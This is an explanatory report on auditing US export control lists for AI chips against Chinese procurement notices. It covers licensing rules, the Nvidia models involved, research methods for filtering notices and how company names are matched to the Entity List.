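# Using open procurement records to audit gaps in AI export control lists

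## What export control lists do and what counts as a gap

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods may leave a country, where they may go and who may use them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, controls exports of commercial goods that also have military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. Since 2022 those goods have included the chips used to train and run advanced AI models. BIS also publishes lists of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without its permission. Researchers and journalists check these lists against public records in China, chiefly tenders, contract awards and company ownership filings. They look for organisations that the lists miss, and for listed organisations that get the chips anyway.

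Export control lists are one tool of compute governance, meaning policy that steers AI development by controlling or monitoring access to computing power. The same chip can serve a hospital or a missile designer, so a government that wants to block only some users has to know the end user, the organisation that finally uses the chip after any resellers have handled it. If the government cannot find this out, it can only bar exports to the whole country or allow them.

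### Rules about the chip and where it goes

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item's technical classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide from the international law firm Morrison Foerster. The rules based on item and country, which can be called the product rules, apply whoever the buyer is.

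The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS puts data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in its most tightly controlled class, and lower thresholds apply to chips with high performance for their silicon area.

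For most of the period since 2022, BIS has reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The alternative is case-by-case review, in which officials judge each application on its facts. Neither is strictly a ban, but few firms plan a business around overcoming a presumption of denial.

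The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts Hong Kong as part of China, and the rules also cover Macau. Guidance that BIS issued in May 2026 confirms that advanced chips need a licence, wherever they are going, if the firm receiving them or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia therefore needs a licence for its chips, just as one in Shanghai does. Since November 2026, a further rule has required licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to such firms.

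Most of these chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia designs them in California and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, so they could be shipped from Taiwan to Shenzhen without passing through the United States. This used to matter a great deal. In a 2022 study of chip purchases by the PLA, China's armed forces, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that the US rule on military buyers did not apply to chips that foreign plants made and shipped from outside the United States, even when an American firm had designed them.

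Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories all depend on American tools or design software, so the rule reaches nearly every advanced chip. BIS included a version for advanced computing chips in its October 2022 controls and extended the approach in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The version for computing chips applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised its chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

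### The Nvidia models that appear in the records

Six Nvidia models recur in the Chinese records and in the studies built on them.

| Model | Restricted for China from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | August 2022 by letter to Nvidia, October 2022 by rule | Licence required |
| H100 | August 2022 by letter to Nvidia, October 2022 by rule | Licence required |
| A800 | October 2023 rule, generally effective 17 November 2023 | Licence required |
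| H800 | October 2023 rule, generally effective 17 November 2023 | Licence required |
| H20 | April 2025 by letter to Nvidia | Licence required; sales resumed from mid-2025, but Nvidia no longer ships it to China |
| H200 | Its launch (announced November 2023) | Licence required, with case-by-case review since January 2026; Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |

The first controls, in October 2022, set a threshold that combined processing performance with the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia slowed that exchange on the A100 and H100 to make the A800 and H800, which it could still sell in China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test, and both models came under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power but fast memory. The Trump administration halted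 its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, an explainer on the technology site Built In.

These dates determine what a procurement record can prove. A Chinese university that bought A800s in the spring of 2023 was buying a chip Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell there. The same purchase a year later would have needed a licence. But the date on the record is not the date of import, so a chip on sale in 2024 may have entered the country before the rule changed.

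### Rules about the recipient

The Entity List, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names foreign parties that need a licence, usually refused, to receive goods under US export rules. For most entries, the requirement covers everything under BIS's jurisdiction, including ordinary parts and software that anyone else in China could buy freely. It applies whether the listed party is the purchaser, the end user or a company in between. BIS adds names in batches after a vote by a committee of several departments, and publishes them in notices such as BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025).

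The Military End User List is a separate BIS list of parties judged to be military users. It is narrower because its licence requirement covers only certain goods. It is also incomplete by design. The regulations define a military end user in general terms that include the armed services, the national police and organisations whose work supports military uses, and this definition binds exporters whether or not BIS has listed the customer. For example, the licence requirement for those goods still applies if an exporter knows that an unlisted customer is a PLA research institute.

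A missing name has a different legal meaning on each list. An organisation absent from the Entity List is not subject to that list's restrictions, but if it is absent from the Military End User List, the exporter must still determine whether it is a military end user, and may get this wrong or make little effort. Screening often consists only of a search for the customer's name, so auditors care about both lists.

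CSET's study shows that the lists could do little by themselves. Its researchers identified 97 individual AI chips in public PLA purchase records, nearly all of American design, and concluded that probably none had needed an export licence. Most of the purchases were for graphics processors, which were not then a controlled product, and the suppliers were Chinese companies that neither list named, so exporters had no rule to violate. The October 2022 controls, which came a few months later, added a product rule for chips.

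### The January 2026 policy on the H200

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the product rule for some chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The five older models in the table are also under both limits, but the rule requires that a chip was on commercial sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, argued in a BIS press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

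Under these conditions, the exporter must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and that the computing power sent to China in a given product is no more than half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, usually by sampling. The buyer must have physical security and procedures for screening its own customers. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips must enter the United States before going on to China, and a 25 per cent tariff applies when they enter.

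This does not help a listed organisation. To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List, that the chips are not for a military end user or a military end use, and that no such party will have remote access to them. The military condition uses the general definition, so it also excludes military users that BIS has never listed. Applications without this certification face a presumption of denial, as do shipments to China from third countries and transfers between companies inside China, so a licensed buyer cannot simply resell its H200s to a university.

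The rule's weak point is that the exporter relies on the buyer's account of its screening procedures and on a list of intended remote users that it must get from the buyer or others in the transaction. BIS has said it will check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", which commits it to very little. The rule excludes an unlisted company that quietly does military work, but the exclusion has no effect until somebody notices that work.

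Few H200s have reached mainland buyers through licensed sales. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Beijing then held back approval for large-scale imports, leaving around 600,000 of the chips in storage in Hong Kong, though several big internet companies obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20 and H200, in the quarter to 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its quarterly forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). An H200 found in 2026 with anyone outside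 those ten companies therefore probably arrived some other way.

### An invented purchase

Suppose a provincial university in China that does no military work wants a server with eight H100 chips for weather modelling. It publishes a tender notice, which is a request for bids. A local firm that assembles computer systems wins the contract and buys the server from a trading company in Singapore. None of the three is on any list, so an exporter who checked their names would find no match.

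The sale is still illegal without a licence. Each chip has more than three times the threshold TPP, the destination is China, and the foreign direct product rule puts chips made in Taiwan under US jurisdiction. BIS would review an application under the presumption of denial, because the January 2026 policy covers only shipments from the United States. If the university got its server, the failure would be in enforcing the product rule. Adding the university to the Entity List would change almost nothing for the H100, and there would be no grounds for it.

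If the H100s were replaced with modest graphics cards that fall under every threshold, the sale would be lawful without a licence unless one of the three parties were listed or the university were a military end user. The list would then be almost the only control on the sale. The buyer's status also matters a great deal for H200s shipped directly from the United States under the January policy, because it determines whether an application can overcome the presumption of denial. A missing name therefore matters most where the product rules are loose, and the American rules on the H200 loosened in 2026.

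### What an audit can find

A list gap is an organisation that appears to meet the grounds for listing but is not on the list. The auditor makes this judgement from public records. Officials may hold evidence that points the other way, or may have considered listing the organisation and decided against it.

The most obvious gap is an unlisted buyer, such as a defence laboratory that publishes tenders for AI servers under its own name but is on neither list. If the laboratory is clearly part of the armed forces, the military end-user definition already covers it, and listing it would mostly help exporters who do not read Chinese tenders. Listing is more useful when the buyer is a civilian university or a private firm that does some military work on the side, since an exporter could honestly miss the connection.

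Auditors also find unlisted intermediaries, companies that buy a product to resell, install or rent it to someone else. All the contracts for American-designed chips in CSET's study went to intermediaries. An intermediary's name is often the only Chinese name an exporter sees, so a list that names every military buyer can still fail if it omits intermediaries. CSET's researchers doubted that regulators could keep up, given the variety of possible vendors and how hard the chips are to track.

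An unlisted subsidiary of a listed firm is a more legal kind of list gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Affiliates Rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to any firm at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. The agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a subsidiary with its own legal identity is not restricted merely because its parent is.

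An enforcement gap exists when a listed or otherwise barred organisation still obtains controlled goods. The university with its eight H100s would count as well, because the product rule bars it even though no list names it. Showing an enforcement gap takes more proof than showing that a name is missing from a list. An award notice, the published result of a tender, shows that a buyer selected a supplier but not that the chips arrived. Even if delivery is confirmed, the sale might have been licensed, or the chips might have entered China before the restriction.

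One purchase can involve both kinds of gap. If a listed institute awards a contract for H100 servers to an unlisted trading company and the servers arrive, the delivery is an enforcement gap and the company's absence from the list may be a list gap. Listing the company might close that route for a while, but it would not reveal to BIS who sold the company the chips. Chinese award notices seldom name anyone above the winning bidder in the supply chain.

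## What Chinese procurement notices record and how AI purchases are found in them

Chinese public bodies advertise much of what they buy. A PLA unit that wants a server can post a request for bids, collect offers and post the result, and public universities and state-owned arms companies do much the same. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA publishes notices to attract offers from companies that have not traditionally sold to the military.

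### Kinds of notice

The PLA has its own procurement platform, where it posts purchases and other notices, such as a supplier ban in February 2026. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, reports that the PLA barred Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, an IT firm with 266 employees, from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. Universities announce their own purchases, and commercial websites such as Zhiliao collect notices from many buyers.

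| Notice | What it usually contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement intention | A planned purchase, in outline | Whether a tender will follow |
| Tender notice or request for quotations | The item, often with a detailed specification, and a deadline | Whether anyone made an acceptable offer |
| Winning-bid announcement | The chosen supplier, usually the price, often the rival bidders | Whether the goods arrived |
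| Sole-source announcement | The one supplier the buyer will deal with, and the item | Whether the goods arrived |

The last two are award notices. Even they can be provisional, because many carry a deadline by which other vendors may protest the choice.

Published accounts often fail to distinguish these stages. Burgiss (2025), in *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, wrote that Chinese institutions had "procured NVIDIA chips as if no rules existed". Two of the paper's six examples are procurement intentions from the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. One, from July 2024, was for servers with H100s, and the other, from January 2025, included a server with eight H100s. No sale had yet taken place in either case. Burgiss works for Exovera, a company that sells access to the records and so has a commercial interest in presenting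 plans as purchases.

A real award also supports less than a headline may suggest. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), published by Reuters in November 2026, reported a purchase made the month before by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the Entity List. The university's result notice, dated 21 October, gives a supplier and a total price of 874,700 yuan for two H200 cards, but does not confirm delivery or the cards' origin, according to *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (EconoTimes, 2026). "Selected a supplier for" would have been safer wording than "bought".

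### Fields and blanks

CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* gives the fullest public description of a notice's contents. It contains 343 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. Each notice has a title, a purchasing body, a type, a publication date and a block of free text, and some also have a project number. CSET's researchers read the free text and extracted by hand the supplier in 331 cases, the end user in 232 and the price in 205.

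The file lists 343 purchasing bodies but only 232 end users, which makes it harder to check export control lists against it. The purchasing body is typically a large branch of an organisation, such as the PLA's former Strategic Support Force, and the unit that will use the equipment is named further down, if at all. In about a third of the file, readers can tell that the military is buying but not which part of it.

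Suppliers are much easier to find. In a competitive purchase, the notice ranks two or three bidders, and the one marked "number one" normally wins. The losing bidders are useful too, because bidding for a PLA contract shows that a company is willing to sell to the PLA.

Prices need more care because many buyers bundle different products into one purchase. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes an award by Peking University's Health Science Centre for a single lot containing an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server. A reader could not work out what the Nvidia part cost from a single price for such a lot. Northwestern Polytechnical's notice covers only the two cards, so each cost about 437,000 yuan, or roughly $64,000. C4ADS found restricted Nvidia chips in large mixed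 orders often enough to think that bundling makes them harder for American regulators to spot.

The PLA also removes parts of what it publishes, for reasons CSET could not determine. In the 2020 file, a string of up to four Xs marks these cuts. CSET itself removed telephone numbers, email addresses and anything that would reveal where it had collected the notices, and marked those cuts with six or more Xs. Some buyers conceal their names. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* describes concealed purchasers as generally sensitive, state-controlled organisations, and unnamed universities as often military schools. These guesses are sensible, but an auditor cannot use them to establish whether a buyer is on the Entity List.

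Classified contracts do not appear in these notices. The PLA awarded nearly 2,000 of them between March and December 2020, according to *AMD, NVIDIA, Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army, Warns Report*, a news account of CSET's 2022 chip study.

### A request for sixteen H100s

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

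A lawful sale would have needed a licence, both because of the chip and because the laboratory belongs to the PLA. A supplier is also unlikely to have had H100s bought legally before the restriction, because Nvidia had barely begun shipping them when it took effect.

The number of chips gives some idea of the work. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Stored at two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and one with 32 billion takes up 64, so three chips could just about hold both. Sixteen would make sense for adapting the models to the laboratory's own data or for serving many users at once, but they are far too few to train a model of that size from scratch.

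Radar and heat sensors detect an object by its electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, so research with this stated purpose could help to find or hide aircraft and ships. It could also be fairly academic, and the published summary is too short to tell.

A tender lists no supplier, so this one cannot be used to identify an unlisted intermediary. It also does not show that the laboratory got its chips. McFaul and Bresnick do not name the laboratory or reproduce the notice, so anyone looking for a matching award would first have to find the notice again.

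Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. A laboratory that asked for H100s by name evidently disagreed, and McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of tenders for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They add that many of the notices they read require domestic technology, and that they cannot estimate how much American hardware the PLA uses.

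### How CSET filtered two years of awards

A researcher can recognise a request like that one by reading it, but finding every AI purchase among tens of thousands of notices for goods such as boots, boilers and dental chairs requires a filter. The best-documented filter comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which studies awards published in 2023 and 2024 by the PLA and, less often, by state-owned defence companies.

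The definition of AI used to identify purchases covers any award that "may involve the development or deployment of AI-enabled systems", hardware that may contain or enable such systems, and data collection, processing or labelling. It excludes anything medical. The word "may" makes the definition broad, so it includes specialised chips, drones, virtual-reality equipment and a good deal of ordinary data work.

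The filter then ran in this order:

1. A search for more than 300 Chinese terms, such as those for "neural network", "target recognition" and "swarm", picked out notices that might be relevant.
2. A check of each remaining notice's title against two further lists of words put it in the AI or the non-AI group. Words such as "server", "GPU", "drone" and "data" counted for AI. Words such as "hospital", "classroom", "canteen" and "maintenance" counted against it.
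3. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap language model, judged every notice separately, using a fixed prompt based on the definition.
4. If the title check and the model agreed, the researchers accepted the result. If they disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.

Three invented notices illustrate how the method sorts purchases. The first, titled "GPU server purchase", mentions deep learning in its text. It passes the opening search, the title check classifies it as AI, the model presumably does too, and it enters the dataset without anyone reading it. The second is for a "smart classroom" with facial-recognition cameras. The title check classifies it as non-AI, but the model may well classify it as AI because of the cameras, in which case a person has to decide. The third is for "server maintenance". Its title contains one word from the AI list and one from the non-AI list, and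 the published method has no rule for that case.

Human readers review only the notices on which the title check and the model disagree. This saves a great deal of labour, but the readers never see a mistake that both make. Both tend to include anything resembling computing hardware, so the most likely shared mistake is including an ordinary server that will never run an AI model.

The opening search can also miss notices, and no later step recovers them. Its list includes the Chinese phrases for "graphics processor" and "large model" but not the Latin letters "GPU", the word "server" or any Nvidia product name. "GPU" and "server" appear only in the title list, which is applied to notices that have already passed the opening search. The search would therefore miss a notice for "two H100 servers" with no other technical vocabulary. Such notices are probably uncommon, since most buyers describe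 what a machine is for, but they are directly relevant to an audit of chip purchases.

After filtering, gpt-4.1-mini extracted the project title, the winner, the price, the other bidders and their bids from each notice. Most notices were winning-bid announcements, which list up to three bidders. The researchers checked a subset by hand and call the method accurate, but they publish no error rate for the extraction or the sorting.

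McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related award notices. Of these, 2,090 include a price, and the prices total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. After merging subsidiaries into parent companies where they could, the researchers counted 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and 3,789 that had appeared as bidders. The total contract value is tiny beside a Chinese defence budget of several hundred billion dollars, and the researchers do not present the collection as representative of everything the PLA buys.

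A set of notices from January to April 2023 is missing, so only May to December can be compared across the two years. The number of AI-related awards in those months rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 per cent, although the study reports it as 16 per cent. Their value rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

The choice of search words strongly affects which notices are found. Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, searched more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020 for two Chinese words that both mean roughly "smart" or "intelligent" and flagged 1,617 tenders, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025). CSET found well over a thousand more notices in two years than Datenna found in more than five. The two collections differ, so the comparison is loose, but a two-word search will miss a purchase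 that mentions only neural networks. It will also pick up smart libraries and smart campuses, which CSET's exclusion list removes by name.

### Searching for named chips

An export control auditor may not care whether a purchase is for AI. The product rules apply to chips, so the obvious approach is to search for the chips by name.

CSET's 2022 study *Silicon Twist* began with 66,000 purchase records from 2020, the same set that had supplied the 343 contracts in CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* a year earlier. A keyword search for various kinds of processors cut the records to 323 contracts. Of those, 24 explicitly mentioned advanced chips, and only 11 of the 24 gave a quantity. For a 2024 New York Times investigation, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 documents for restricted chips and the servers that would contain them, and found 12 state-affiliated buyers.

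WireScreen, a company that sells data on more than 20 million Chinese businesses, ran a similar search and collected more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them specify a chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Some records also include detailed requirements. In January 2024, for example, a cyber unit that wanted servers with A100-class chips required that they run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

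WireScreen's records start in 2019, but the A100 was not restricted until 2022, so the 177 records do not amount to 177 breaches. WireScreen's announcement places the 70 A800 records in the year or so when that chip was legal to sell in China. The most important records for enforcement are those for the H100 and any A100 notices after October 2022, but the announcement does not include a count of those A100 notices.

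WireScreen's title describes the PLA as "acquiring" the chips, but "sought" is more accurate, because WireScreen itself reports failed tenders and supplier shortages among the records. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same 540 records as occasions when PLA units and academies sought particular models, and adds that the records do not indicate whether controlled items reached the military. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* also describes units that tried to get the hardware. WireScreen sells tools that exporters and agencies can use to check Chinese customers, so it benefits from the stronger claim. That is a reason to read its summary sceptically, though not to doubt that the notices exist.

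Searching for chips by name misses notices that leave the name out. WireScreen found that military units often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur, so that the transaction looks like a purchase of domestic equipment. If the notice gives only the server's brand, the count misses the chip. C4ADS (2026) counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, in purchases by universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It included only chips that the documents mention explicitly, so it considers its totals almost certainly too low.

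### Searching by specification

Some notices omit the chip's name but describe it so closely that only one product fits. In *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Cheung identified chips this way in tenders from late 2025. At least seven institutions had asked for chips labelled "domestic" with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, according to Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200*. Nvidia's H200 matches both figures, while Huawei's Ascend 910B, a leading Chinese alternative, has 64 gigabytes and about 1.8 terabytes per second.

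Henan University of Economics and Law asked for the H20 but gave a specification well beyond what an H20 can do, as did China National Nuclear Corporation in a filing of 31 October 2025. A search by chip name would have recorded both as requests for H20s.

Cheung took the records as evidence that the controls had imposed real constraints until January 2026. That is a fair reading, since buyers who can easily get what they want legally have little reason to mislabel it. But a specification shows only what the buyer requested, and the supplier might have delivered something else, or nothing.

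This method can identify a chip only if its specifications are unusual, as with the H200's 141 gigabytes of memory. It cannot separate an A100 from an A800, or an H100 from an H800, because Nvidia did not change the memory in the versions it made for China. A notice that gives only memory size and memory bandwidth could therefore describe a chip that was legal to export to China in the summer of 2023 or one that was not. The method will also become less reliable as rivals match Nvidia's specifications. Huawei has announced 144 gigabytes for its Ascend 950, due at the end of 2026, and once that chip is on sale, a request for "at least 141 gigabytes" will no longer indicate an Nvidia chip.

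### Reading tenders instead of awards

McFaul and colleagues used awards to find out who supplies the PLA. Probasco and colleagues wanted to know what the PLA is trying to build, so they applied the same filter to requests from the same two years (procurement intentions, procurement announcements, requests for quotations and open tenders) and found more than 9,000. They used a language model to translate the documents into English, then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese for the passages they analysed.

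Tenders are far more detailed than award notices. One tender was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Another specified storage for five million faces and five million vehicles. A third was for stress-testing encryption methods, including one that was probably MISTY1, a standard the Japanese government used until 2013. An award notice for that last project might contain little more than a title, a company and a price.

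Probasco and colleagues conclude from this detail that the PLA is experimenting with AI for command, surveillance, targeting, psychological operations and cyber warfare, with special attention to finding American ships and submarines and countering American satellites. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months, which they take as a sign of prototyping. They do not count requests by technique or task, because many notices are too vague and others cover several techniques or tasks. They also do not know whether any project produced something that worked.

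In an audit of the lists, tenders can reveal an unlisted buyer and what it wants, but not an unlisted supplier. Tender counts are also hard to compare with award counts. One project can produce an intention notice, a tender and an award, and a failed tender may run again, so 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards do not imply that a third of requests succeed. *China's Military AI Wish List* leaves semiconductors for later work, so it mostly excludes chip purchases.

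### Who could repeat the searches

CSET's 2025 study has the method that is easiest to replicate. McFaul and colleagues publish all three keyword lists, the definition and the name of the model, so another team could run the keyword steps exactly on its own collection of notices. That team could reproduce the language-model step only approximately, because McFaul and colleagues do not publish the prompt and a different model would label some notices differently.

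The notices themselves are harder to get. Probasco and colleagues quote from tenders but cite none of them, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. They invite readers with questions to write to them. C4ADS keeps its documents in its own holdings and offers them on request. WireScreen provides the full report *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) only to people who request access on the report's page. Exovera's records require a subscription.

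The 343 notices from 2020 are the main exception. CSET published their text along with machine translations, which it warns are poor at rendering the names of Chinese organisations. Anyone who reads Chinese can check whether those contracts concern AI and whether CSET recorded the suppliers correctly. But the file leaves out the other 66,000 or so records, so nobody can use it to find AI contracts that CSET missed.

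Readers can sometimes look up civilian buyers' notices without the vendor. Burgiss gives the project numbers, dates and winning companies for two Tsinghua University purchases from the summer of 2024, 20240391 for H100 cards and 20240597 for H800 cards. Readers can use these details to look for the notices on the university's site or a commercial tender platform, if they are still there.

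## Matching company names to the lists and tracing who owns them

An award notice gives the supplier's legal name in Chinese characters, while the Entity List and the Military End User List give names in the Latin alphabet, usually with aliases and addresses. Before concluding that a supplier is missing from a list, an auditor has to check that it doesn't appear there under another spelling. Deciding whether two records refer to the same organisation is called entity matching. If the supplier is absent, the auditor then has to find out whether a listed organisation owns it.

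### Why a name search fails

A Chinese company's legal name normally has four parts: the place of registration, a trade name, the line of business and the legal form. Translators render all but the trade name fairly predictably. They can translate the trade name by sound or by meaning, and the company may prefer an English brand that follows neither.

The server maker Sugon has the Chinese trade name Shuguang, which means "dawn", so looking up the characters in a dictionary would not produce "Sugon". BIS listed the company in a 2019 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. The notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry*, gave eight other names for it, including Dawning, Shuguang, Zhongke Dawn and Zhongke Shuguang.

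That notice also updated the entry for the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university that BIS had listed in February 2015. Since then the university had bought goods as "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not on the list. "Guofang Keji" is the romanised Chinese for "defence technology". The two names share only the word "University", and for more than four years a search of the list for the second would have found nothing. The university was subject to the listing throughout, because BIS applies a listing to the organisation wherever it operates.

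Other aliases differ by a few letters. An older copy of the list in the University of Georgia's *Export Control* gives Northwestern Polytechnical University three aliases, which leave out "ern", "al" or both. The list also contains mistakes. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected typographical errors in 27 entries, 11 of them Chinese, including the entries for Northwestern Polytechnical and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The notice announcing the corrections spells one newly listed company "NetForward" in its explanation and "Netforward" in its list of additions.

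Spelling Chinese names in Latin letters also loses information. Company names in pinyin, the standard system, usually omit tone marks, so "Huaxin" could stand for several trade names written with different characters and used by unrelated companies. A listing may cover only part of an organisation. BIS lists individual institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, such as its National Time Service Center, so a notice that gives only the Academy as the buyer matches none of those entries.

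### From a Chinese name to a decision

If an auditor mistakes two organisations for one (a false match), an ordinary civilian purchase can look like an enforcement gap. A missed match, in which the auditor treats one organisation as two, can make a listed supplier look like a list gap.

Auditors have no official procedure, but they usually follow one similar to the screening that banks and exporters do. In an invented example, a supplier sells servers in Beijing under the Chinese trade name Landeng ("blue lamp").

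1. Normalise the name. The auditor removes differences in punctuation, spacing and character width, and sets aside the legal form, the equivalent of "Co., Ltd." The place stays, because Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Shenzhen Fudan Microelectronics are separate companies with separate entries on the Entity List.
2. Convert it into English in several ways. Here that gives "Beijing Landeng Computing", "Beijing Blue Lamp Computing" and "Beijing Blue Light Computing".
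3. Compare every version with every name and alias on the lists, and keep the pairs whose similarity score passes a threshold. Suppose two survive, "Blue Light Computing Technology" and "Landeng Computing".
4. Look the supplier up in the Chinese company registry, which gives its Unified Social Credit Code, registered address and former names, and check these against what is known of each candidate. "Blue Light" has the same floor of the same building. "Landeng Computing" turns out to write its name with different characters and to have another code.
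5. Send any pair that is still doubtful to a person who reads Chinese.

The simplest score for step 3 is based on edit distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. "Northwestern Polytechnical University" has 37 characters, and turning it into its listed alias "Northwest Polytechnic University" takes five deletions, so the score is 1 − 5/37, or 0.86. Turning "Harbin Institute of Technology", which has 30 characters, into "Wuhan Institute of Technology" also takes five edits, so the score is 0.83. The scores are close even though the first pair names one university and the second names two in different provinces. The two names of the defence university score far below either pair.

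Other measures give more weight to the start of a string, or sort the words before comparing them. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm*, the documentation for a widely used sanctions database, describes a search in two stages. The first collects a broad set of candidates, and the second scores them, with a default threshold of 0.7 that users can raise to 0.8 or 0.85 to reduce false matches. The software lowers the score when countries or addresses disagree. OpenSanctions warns that its matching is less precise for Chinese and other non-Western scripts, especially when the two names are in different scripts, and that phonetic methods do not work on Chinese characters at all, which makes step 2 very important.

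Regulators do not supply a threshold either. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions, has a public search tool that combines character, string and phonetic matching (OFAC, *How does Sanctions List Search work?*, 2021). When asked which threshold to use, OFAC (2014) said it could not recommend one. An auditor has good reason to set it low, because steps 4 and 5 can remove false matches but cannot recover pairs that step 3 discarded.

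Language models may match names better than letter counting does. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested them on 2,756 pairs of names and addresses built from OFAC's lists. The older methods gave similar average scores to the two kinds of hard pair, plausible variants of one name and different names that looked alike. Compared with the best older method, the larger language models cut false matches by 92 per cent and raised the detection rate by 11 per cent, but they were more than 10,000 times slower. Using them only on uncertain pairs, as the paper proposes, cut the running time by 45 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

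The test covered ten Western countries, which Allen and Hatfield chose because they could check the results themselves, and another language model wrote the hard variants. The results support sending hard pairs to a better judge, but they don't give an error rate for Chinese names. A model could well match Shuguang to Sugon, but it has much less information to go on with an obscure reseller in Changsha.

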